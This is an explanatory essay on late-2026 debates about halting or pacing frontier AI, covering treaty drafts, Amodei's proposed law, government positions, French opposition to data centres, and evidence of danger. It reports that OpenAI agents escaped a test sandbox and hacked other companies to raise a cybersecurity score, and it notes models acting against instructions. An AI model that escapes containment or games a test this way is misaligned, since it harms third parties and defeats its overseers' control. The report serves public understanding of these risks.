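The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of PauseAI's and was already below what frontier models took to train in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but use compute as a substitute because it is easier to measure. They call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

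A limit on operations only works if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities declared to the treaty's technical body. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break that limit fairly easily.

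The draft also bans some research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve in five years what takes 243 times as many operations today. They would therefore prohibit or control work on more efficient general training methods and better AI chips, while leaving applied research alone. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would get asylum.

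The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body under a director-general would handle the daily work. The council could order an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues would partly offset this by having both countries run their own intelligence and verification efforts.

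Punishment would start with extra monitoring, the loss of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it with a cyberattack or destroy its hardware with military force. That country would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. These rules would also apply to countries outside the treaty. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first and could still face an attack if it resumed forbidden work.

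It is hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear powers, accepting a strike on its own data centres as a routine matter of law. Between them, this last resort is closer to ordinary deterrence than to policing. Against smaller countries it could work more like enforcement, but it would be unfair because the two leading AI powers would decide when to use it.

The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a record of solving control problems over several years and agree that their methods work. They would also want strong safeguards against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. They set no fixed test for these conditions. Changing the treaty would require both council members, the United States and China, to agree, so either could keep the ban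 in place after the other thought the problem was solved.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. In the sequence they sketch, the American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later the two countries would notify each other of large training runs and test ways of checking chips before accepting the limits. A single meeting between Trump and Xi could at best have produced the declaration.

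### What would happen to existing AI

Many people already use AI for work, study and research, and PauseAI says almost all existing AI would stay legal under a treaty to stop the race. Most future AI would be legal too, it says, because the ban covers only the most powerful general systems. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images. Trazzi argues in Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* that if the two countries stopped building more dangerous models, they could improve the systems people already have, "like medical AI".

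The MIRI draft broadly supports this reply. It would let companies keep running their existing models, and the technical body could permit very large training runs for medicine under supervision. Sloan argues that the world would need decades to absorb what it already has, and he has often heard the same from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark has no obvious interest in understating what new models would add.

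A treaty could still interrupt services that it was supposed to leave alone if it came into force before enough inspectors were ready. If inspectors could not rule out that a group of chips was being used for forbidden training, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect that, with current technology, many facilities would need either permanent inspectors or a shutdown until better monitoring exists.

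The reply also depends on existing models being safe to keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think models could contribute enough to AI research to bring superintelligence much sooner. They warned that if models that could do so appeared, a treaty would have to control their use as well as the training of new ones. Axios described the summer of 2026 as one of extraordinary leaps in capabilities, so a treaty signed now might have to restrict some of the most useful things existing models do.

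None of this preserves the benefits of future, better general models. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some of those benefits, along with the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they think racing is more dangerous. The losses might be modest for a pause of two or three years, but the halt they propose could last for decades, and people who are ill now would not live to see the end of it.

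## The case for continuing AI development, at a slower pace or at full speed

Several heads of large AI companies favour pacing, which means slowing frontier development through tests, waiting periods or government powers, without a general halt. The US administration rejects even pacing. In December 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged Europe to invest faster in AI.

### A brake for later

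In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which is a single sentence long, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signers want the US government to help build a verifiable way to slow AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown in July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes what they want as tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

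The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios.

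The case for the letter is that a way to slow AI development takes years to build. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments that wait until they need one will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can accept this argument, which helps explain why so many employees of competing companies signed.

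The letter's breadth is also its main weakness, because people who disagree about what to do next year could all sign it. The signers did not specify what would justify slowing AI development or who would decide. In its statement of support, OpenAI expects a need for pacing only "at some point in the future", while some of the marchers' allies think that point has already passed.

### Amodei's proposed law

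In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. He also wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together with industry, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

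On 30 November, two weeks after the Paris march, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. The technology commentator Parekh explains most of the details in *AI* (2026). A developer would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when it began training the model or using it internally, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and its makers can lose control of it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors keep examiners inside large banks.

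The government could also block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Parekh compares the combined powers to a licence to train and thinks they are the most far-reaching part of the plan, although they got the least attention.

Amodei had considered setting the pace either by limiting the compute that companies use for research on new capabilities or by blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. He now prefers the second approach, capability thresholds, because it rewards a company for making its models safer. Unlike the compute limits in the MIRI draft treaty, these thresholds work only if tests reliably detect dangerous abilities.

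### How much a waiting period would slow things down

The most novel of the five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Customers would not necessarily have to wait for the model, because the limit covers only its use in AI development.

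An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model, each new model doubles the speed of its research, and the company does no work on the following model during a wait. Without any waits it would finish its fifth model after 349 days, only 11 days after the fourth. Waits between the models would change the date of the fifth as follows:

| Wait after each model | Fifth model finished | Gap between fourth and fifth |
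| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 349 | 11 days |
| 14 days | Day 405 | 25 days |
| 60 days | Day 589 | 71 days |
| 90 days | Day 709 | 101 days |

The wait makes little difference at first and a large one later, when new models would otherwise appear within days of each other. This suits Amodei's aim of stopping the process from accelerating out of control. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because a company could keep working during the wait with its staff and older models. It would also depend on how regulators defined a new model, since a developer could try to present a large improvement as a series of small updates.

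An American waiting period would not bind Chinese developers. Three waiting periods of 60 days or two of 90 would use up the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, if each delayed American companies by its full length. Amodei's response is to keep the export controls, so that Chinese developers have fewer chips to use in catching up. But he also wants China to cooperate on safety, and the Chinese government may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

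### Why Amodei opposes a general pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against the marchers' demand, which would stop China too. Amodei can still reject a joint stop if he thinks China would cheat without being caught, but then his disagreement with the marchers is about verification.

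Amodei's claim that AI can be built safely matters more. He began his career as a biologist and hoped to find treatments for major diseases. He thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. In his view, good choices could make the risks "very small". If he is right, a halt would give up medical progress for little extra safety. The organisers of the march think no developer, however careful, yet knows how to make those choices well enough.

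His position also differs slightly from the Anthropic Institute's July statement about joining a verified pause. A company that expects to join such a pause presumably thinks it could be desirable. Amodei may have meant only an open-ended or unverified halt, but he did not say so.

Amodei stays in the race and relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice that attracts good researchers, which pressures competitors to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

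### What the companies did without a law

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic had also agreed in October to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

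Anthropic itself waits only 14 days, though, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait. In the example above, a 14-day wait delays the fifth model by eight weeks, while a 60-day wait, the shortest he wants in law, delays it by eight months.

OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training its most capable models in September. In a memo, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Developers would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards. As Parekh points out, Altman and Brockman named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

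VandeHei and Allen summarise reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. So there is support inside the companies for something close to what the marchers want, at least for a while.

### The Manchester Compact

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

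The G20 is a useful place to try this, since the United States and China are members. The proposal is closer to pacing than to the marchers' treaty, because none of its four subjects requires anyone to stop training. Governments could easily endorse human control in general and go on racing, each confident that its own companies had their systems under control. They would find it harder to sign the parts on disclosure and independent checks without changing anything they do.

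Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Like the companies, Britain is therefore hesitating to act alone, although disclosure rules would burden it much less than a halt would burden a leading developer.

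### Objections to pacing

Many critics distrust Anthropic, the company that makes this case most loudly. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

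The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so their number does not measure support for a pause. They also signed before Amodei published his draft principles and announced the delay. But the principles and the delay do not fully answer the accusation, because Anthropic still plans to begin training its next model in January if it is satisfied with its safeguards by then. The broken promise also suggests that competition can lower Anthropic's safety standards as well as raise those of its competitors.

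Earlier in 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a pause days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Scientific American reported a related suspicion among sceptics, who thought such warnings could be a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, mocked the big companies for joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. But a warning can help a company's share price and still be true, and Anthropic's delay of its next model presumably cost it something.

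David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei writes about frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. If the law exempted everyone else, most of the businesses Sacks has in mind would pay nothing. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that covered those would impose the costs Sacks describes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this question. According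 to Willison, it did not sign a July open letter supporting downloadable models, though it says it has never advocated banning them.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks also asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that they can delay training for weeks without a law. A longer delay is harder because competitors can use it to overtake, so Amodei wants one rule for all of them.

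Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That is a fair description of the White House's response, but it seems too sweeping for the industry, since Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the same week that there was no way forward without regulation.

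### The American case for full speed

The Trump administration argues that countries are competing for lasting advantages in AI. According to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. The administration plans to speed up innovation, build infrastructure such as data centres, and lead in international diplomacy and security. In computing, standards and customers often stay with whoever gets there first. If the same is true of AI, even a short delay could put the United States at a lasting disadvantage.

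The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters at a golf tournament in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be guardrails but did not say which, and blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks.

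A lead would help against some of these dangers. The leading country could find weaknesses in its power grids and banks before an enemy did, and it could spend more time on safety than a country trying to catch up. A lead is much less useful if the danger comes from the leader's own systems, as it did in OpenAI's July incident. In the game between two countries described earlier, racing is the better choice whatever China does if the expected loss from uncontrolled AI is small, as Trump's remarks suggest he believes. Amodei thinks the danger is greater but shares the fear of losing to China, so on that point he is closer to Trump than to the marchers.

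Trump and his allies also consider the warnings about AI overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Officials would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and the vice president praised this preference in remarks reported by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

That preference led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it in court. Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting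 responsibility, while Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord gives companies some political cover for spending money on safety, and it mentions possible future laws. But a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment, which is a weak deterrent when the prize is as large as Trump thinks.

On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. "Super Intelligence" can therefore mean an ordinary chatbot in those documents, so negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would have to define the word carefully.

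In early December, Trump broke ground on an expansion of the Arizona factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) presents the project as a way to secure American leadership.

### Macron's call and what it means for a march in France

Macron argued that Europe must compete in AI, or Europeans would only be consumers of American or Chinese technology. "Europe has no choice," he told the Adopt AI conference at the Grand Palais in Paris on 3 December, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术消费者* (2026). He also expected the people who adopted AI fastest to do best in the future economy.

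The day before, Macron had hosted a summit at the Élysée with representatives of 16 countries and 80 companies. Eight European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, ASML, Airbus and Siemens, are leading the main projects announced. Mistral and ASML plan to build computing infrastructure together, and Mistral will develop models for designing cars and aircraft with BMW, Siemens and Airbus. The Élysée also announced 30 other projects and put the total investment at more than €3 billion. It estimated that the eight largest projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's output by 2030–2035, but did not explain how it calculated this.

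The investment is small by American standards. OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September. Much of the money is for industrial tools that most campaigners do not want to ban.

Macron's larger ambition would conflict with a treaty. Kommersant's *Макрон* (2026) reports that he told Politico Europe needed a frontier model of its own and more public and private money for AI. The MIRI draft's limits would bar a European company from training such a model, and so would PauseAI's 2024 proposal unless the company could guarantee the model's safety. A French government that signed either text would give up the chance to catch up just as it had started to fund the effort.

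France's president wanted to join the AI race that the Paris marchers hoped to end. The marchers addressed their demand to Trump and Xi, although French citizens have far more influence over their own government. France would also eventually have to join a treaty between the two leaders, because a European developer could otherwise catch up.

Macron spoke nearly three weeks after the march, and there is no sign that he was responding to it. In the same interview, he also proposed international safety requirements, independent tests before developers release powerful models, and common standards to be discussed with the United States and China. He thinks governments should lead on regulation and companies should be accountable for systemic risks to the economy. He warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate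 AI investment* (2026). French campaigners could press him to propose the tests formally while continuing to oppose a European frontier model.

### What governments would do in 2027

Amodei's proposed law has a slightly better chance of passing in the new year than in the autumn, because the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and are preparing AI legislation in the Senate. Trump could still veto it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he intends his principles for state and foreign laws too, so parts of the plan could advance without federal action.

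| Position | Training stronger models | Checks on developers | Diplomacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty (the marchers) | Prepare to halt it jointly | Build an inspection system | Open US–China talks on a binding stop |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Allow it, with waits and a power to block | Require tests, audits and resident evaluators | Work with China on safety, keep export controls |
| Manchester Compact (Burnham) | No halt proposed | Seek disclosure and independent checks | Negotiate principles through the G20 |
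| Full speed (Trump and Sacks) | Encourage it | Rely on the voluntary accord | Stay ahead of China |
| European investment (Macron) | Fund a European frontier model | Require independent tests before release | Discuss common standards with both powers |

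## Opposition to AI on social and environmental grounds

Many French opponents of AI worry less about superintelligence than about what AI already does to jobs, public services and civil liberties, and about the energy, water and land that data centres use. The treaty that the Paris marchers demanded would give these opponents only a small part of what they want.

### The Hiatus coalition

French organisations formed the Hiatus coalition in February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris, to resist the mass deployment of AI. While PauseAI complained that the summit neglected safety, the coalition accused governments of serving the tech industry's interests, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025).

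Hiatus' founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), lists 22 first signatories, each from a different organisation. They include the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (a human rights league), the trade union Solidaires, unions of magistrates, lawyers and teachers, and the anti-globalisation group Attac, but not Pause IA.

The manifesto says that AI companies need ever more chips and data centres, which increases mining and the use of water and energy, and that they rely on badly treated workers, many of them in poorer countries. It also says that AI takes skills away from people at work, from farming to the arts, and gives managers more control over them. In public services, it says, AI accompanies austerity, and it worsens discrimination by gender, class and race. Hiatus also criticises the European Union's AI Act, which it thinks does more to promote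 the market than to regulate it.

The signatories want democratic control of AI and a "drastic" limit on its uses. heise online's *France* described the coalition as resisting AI in general, but the manifesto leaves open whether some specific applications serve the public interest.

The manifesto makes most of these charges as rhetorical questions, with no figures or examples. Some of the groups behind it have done more detailed work. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, had already campaigned on police technology, welfare algorithms and data centres, as it recalls in *It's not AI, it's state-of-the-art exploitation*. The French family benefits agency, for instance, uses an algorithm to score claimants and decide whose files to check. This requires only a simple statistical model, so halting the training of frontier models would not affect it.

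The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer generally agrees with the organisations in Hiatus, but *Faut-il critiquer l’IA ?* (Bortzmeyer, 2025) argues that their appeal misses the target because it gives AI too large a role. The benefits agency example also fits this objection, since an agency that wants to police poor claimants can do so with or without AI.

Hiatus wants to limit how people use existing AI, whereas the marchers want to stop companies from training stronger models. Hiatus's manifesto doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and the call for the Paris march doesn't mention jobs, public services or energy.

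Other critics on the left would go further than Hiatus. Romaric Godin, a journalist at the news site Mediapart, argues that generative AI would serve capital even if the state took it over, because the state would supply it in abundance as a raw material for the same economy (Guillaud, 2026, *La gauche doit-elle céder au chant de l’IA générative ?*). PauseAI's assurance that people could keep their chatbots would probably not persuade him.

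### The data-centre protests and the evening of 5 November

Data centres give these critics a local target. *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)* (Celnik, 2026) reports that residents of Seine-et-Marne, east of Paris, are organising against one of the largest data centres in Europe. *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (La Lettre, 2026) reported that in September opponents across France were trying to coordinate against a project by the Japanese investor SoftBank, because the industry's lobby, France Datacenter, had got ahead of them. *«On n’en veut pas»* (Hiver, 2026) described the national coordination as still beginning in November.

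Protesters planned actions in at least nine European capitals on 6 and 7 November under the name Stop Dirty Data Centres. More than 100 groups backed the initiative, the first to coordinate such protests across the continent, according to *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki, 2026). They wanted an immediate moratorium on large data centres, under which authorities would suspend permits for a set period or until developers met certain conditions. The European Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would require capacity to grow by about 17 to 25 per cent a year.

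The organisers' call, Stop Dirty Data Centres' *Basta de centros de datos*, argues that data centres take drinking water for cooling, most of all on the hottest days. It says they raise electricity bills, use up grid connections that new housing needs, and create few jobs despite large subsidies. It also blames them for noise, respiratory illness, surveillance and support for wars, and links them to the mental health crisis among young people through the chatbots they run.

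These claims vary in strength. A report on French data centres by EGE (2026), a Paris school of economic intelligence, finds that opponents sometimes exaggerate the environmental harm but are not always wrong. It also finds that developers often give an incomplete account of the economics, especially of local jobs. The carbon argument is weaker in France than in most of Europe because French electricity is mostly nuclear. The effects on water, land and noise depend much more on the site.

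The evening before the European days began, the Paris-region branch of Les Soulèvements de la Terre ("Earth Uprisings") called a public meeting on resisting AI at the Cirque électrique, a venue in the east of Paris, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's programme *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde*. The movement is best known in France for mass protests against farm reservoirs and motorways.

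The programme started at 18:00 with a workshop on replacing the tech giants' services with free and open-source software. A round table on "the price of AI" would then cover the production chain, including the capture of resources, the destruction of land and the exploitation of the click workers who label data. A second round table, on control, would cover imperialism, "technofascism" and the use of AI in farming. The organisers urged people to mobilise against every destructive project that feeds the growth of AI, in the Paris region and elsewhere.

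The evening took place nine days before the march, and the same activist calendar announced both. The Soulèvements feared that companies and governments would use AI to control people. The evening's programme did not mention a treaty or the danger of losing control of AI.

Two days after the march, *IA et data centers* (Devillet, 2026) made a similar case about war. Antoine Devillet belongs to Le nuage était sous nos pieds ("the cloud was under our feet"), a collective that signed the Hiatus manifesto. He argues that the AI industry reduces the risk of its investments by making itself necessary to armies and security services. Steady military contracts make a company less vulnerable to disappointing sales elsewhere. Devillet therefore sees opposing a data centre as part of opposing war, not only as a dispute over land.

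### San Francisco's four demands and Paris's one

Marchers in San Francisco on 14 November wanted to prevent extinction, but also to end data-centre building, the automation of jobs and schooling, and military use of AI. The Paris organisers' call had a single demand, an agreement between Trump and Xi to stop the AI race.

American politics probably influenced the San Francisco list. By June, hundreds of organisations had formed a national coalition under the slogan "No New Data Centers!", according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). Earlier marches in the city had asked for a conditional pause, which offered little to someone worried about a local power bill or a teaching job.

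A treaty that stopped frontier training would meet the San Francisco demands to very different degrees:

| Demand | What the treaty would do |
| --- | --- |
| End data-centre building | Remove one reason to build, but allow new centres for running existing models |
| End the automation of jobs and schooling | Prevent more capable models, but let employers and schools use today's |
| End military use | Little, unless negotiators added a separate ban |
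| Prevent extinction | Address it directly, if the treaty held |

The four demands are also directed at different authorities. A town council can refuse a data centre and a school board can restrict chatbots, but neither can stop a laboratory in another country. Campaigners who make all four demands can therefore win something locally while they wait for a treaty. They can also disagree over almost any settlement, because a government could meet one demand and ignore the other three.

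### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

French sceptics complain that the focus on an apocalypse distracts from the financial bubble, the loss of skills at work, the concentration of wealth, the footprint of data centres and the military use of AI. In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, Noyon (2026) sets out this view, which he largely shares, and then questions it.

These critics also object that warnings about AI ending the world make the technology sound very powerful, which may attract investors. Noyon cites the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which argues that claims of imminent artificial general intelligence help to keep investment flowing.

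This argument is stronger against chief executives than against the marchers. If investors thought a ban on training stronger models was likely, they would have good reason to sell. But while a ban seems unlikely, companies can benefit from the publicity the warnings bring with little harm to their business, even when the people giving the warnings are sincere. The marchers can't do much about this except push for restrictions that would hurt the companies.

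The claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from other concerns about AI is harder to test. Data-centre protests grew a lot in 2026, although these warnings were unusually prominent that autumn, and campaigners formed a national coalition in the United States and a European one within about five months. This suggests that the warnings did not crowd out activism on other issues. They may still take up ministers' time, since a government that spends a summit on hypothetical superintelligence may have less time for welfare algorithms.

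Noyon also has a more philosophical objection. He thinks people who warn of extinction keep shifting from one kind of danger to another. Their examples tend to be existing threats that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, in which people use AI against other people. But they conclude that a superintelligence will choose to get rid of humanity, which someone can doubt while believing all the examples.

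The distinction is useful, but some cases fall between the two. OpenAI's July incident, for example, required neither a malicious user nor agents that wished to harm people.

Noyon isn't sure he and his fellow sceptics are right to dismiss the warnings. He compares the sceptics with geologists who were slow to accept that humans could change the climate, partly because they were used to thinking in long natural cycles. He suspects his own amusement at developers who say they are building "god in a box" could be a similar mistake. The comparison is a good reason to examine the warnings, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

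### One race, two kinds of harm

People who worry about extinction reply that both kinds of harm come from the same race. In their view, companies rush to build data centres, release models early and look for jobs to automate to pay for it all, because they fear being overtaken. Governments relax the rules for them so as not to fall behind. The Hiatus manifesto partly supports this reply, since it says that politicians use competition with the United States and China to silence critics and justify public spending on AI.

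But ending the race would not end all present harm. The benefits agency could go on scoring claimants. Companies that could no longer train better models might even push their existing ones harder into offices and schools to earn back what they had spent. Investors would probably pay for fewer new data centres, though, if no stronger models were coming.

Hiatus thinks Europe has probably already lost the AI race, so it sees public investment in catching up as absurd. If that is right, France would give up little by staying out, but staying out would also do little to slow the leading companies. The argument therefore suits a campaign about French schools and water, but not a campaign to prevent extinction, which would need those companies to slow down.

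The same difference applies to data-centre moratoriums. Turki recounts that Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter conditions. Meanwhile, developers built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia. People who wanted to save Singapore's land and electricity could still call the moratorium a success. But a frontier model trained in Johor would be just as dangerous as one trained in Singapore, so the marchers, unlike the residents of Seine-et-Marne, need a treaty.

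### A narrow demand or a broad alliance

The argument for a narrow demand, like the one that drew Sloan to the July march, is that people can support it while disagreeing about everything else. A doctor who uses AI to read scans could support a treaty, and so could a conservative who doesn't object to data centres or armies. Each additional demand would lose some of these supporters.

But the data-centre campaigns have far more supporters to offer. In Germany, the group AlgorithmWatch collected more than 160,000 signatures over the summer against weaker energy rules for data centres, while Stop The AI Race's marches drew a few hundred people at most. The comparison is rough, because signing a petition is much easier than marching. American opponents have blocked or delayed projects worth over $300 billion since the start of 2025, according to a research firm's count that Turki cites, although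 the delayed projects may still go ahead.

An alliance would face real conflicts. Anti-militarists and civil liberties groups would find the MIRI draft's inspections and possible military strikes very hard to accept, even if they liked having fewer data centres. An agreement run by the United States and China would also not give Hiatus the democratic control it wants.

A protest in Montreal in September showed what an alliance could look like. Outside a large AI conference, an opponent of a planned data centre in Sherbrooke spoke about water, electricity, noise and automated targeting in Gaza. Jeremy Eliosoff of PauseAI also attended and was glad that the risks of advanced AI were becoming a mainstream subject. *« On vit dans une dystopie »* (Maari, 2026) reports that some protesters chanted "burn down data centers", that the demonstration later turned violent, and that a photojournalist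 alleged police had beaten him. Associating with such protests could drive away the moderate supporters that PauseAI's narrow demand is meant to attract.

In France, Hiatus and Pause IA do not seem to have answered each other directly in public. The closest thing to an exchange appeared two weeks after the march in the newspaper of solidaritéS, an ecosocialist movement in French-speaking Switzerland. An editorial by Antoine Dubiau criticised debates about AI for focusing on an existential threat or a bursting bubble and leaving out other questions. In the same issue, solidaritéS's *Vers l'IA-pocalypse?* (2026) interviewed Guillaume Martres, a co-founder of PauseAI's Swiss branch, about the warnings of human extinction. The newspaper introduced him as "notre camarade" ("our comrade"), so at least one organiser for a pause also has ties to the anticapitalist left.

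## How strong is the evidence of danger?

The organisers of the Paris march fear that companies will build an AI system that nobody can control. To cause great harm, such a system would need dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. It would also have to act against its operators' instructions, and the people responsible would have to fail to notice or stop it. Criminals can also misuse an obedient model with dangerous abilities, but tests, safeguards and policing can reduce that risk.

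The evidence of dangerous abilities is now strong, at least for hacking. There is also good evidence that current models sometimes act against instructions. Much less is known about whether people could correct a system far more capable than today's.

### Breaking into networks

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It got through all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to the British government's AI Security Institute.

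AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and the security firm SpecterOps helped. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no weakness that the designers planted for a model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

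| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
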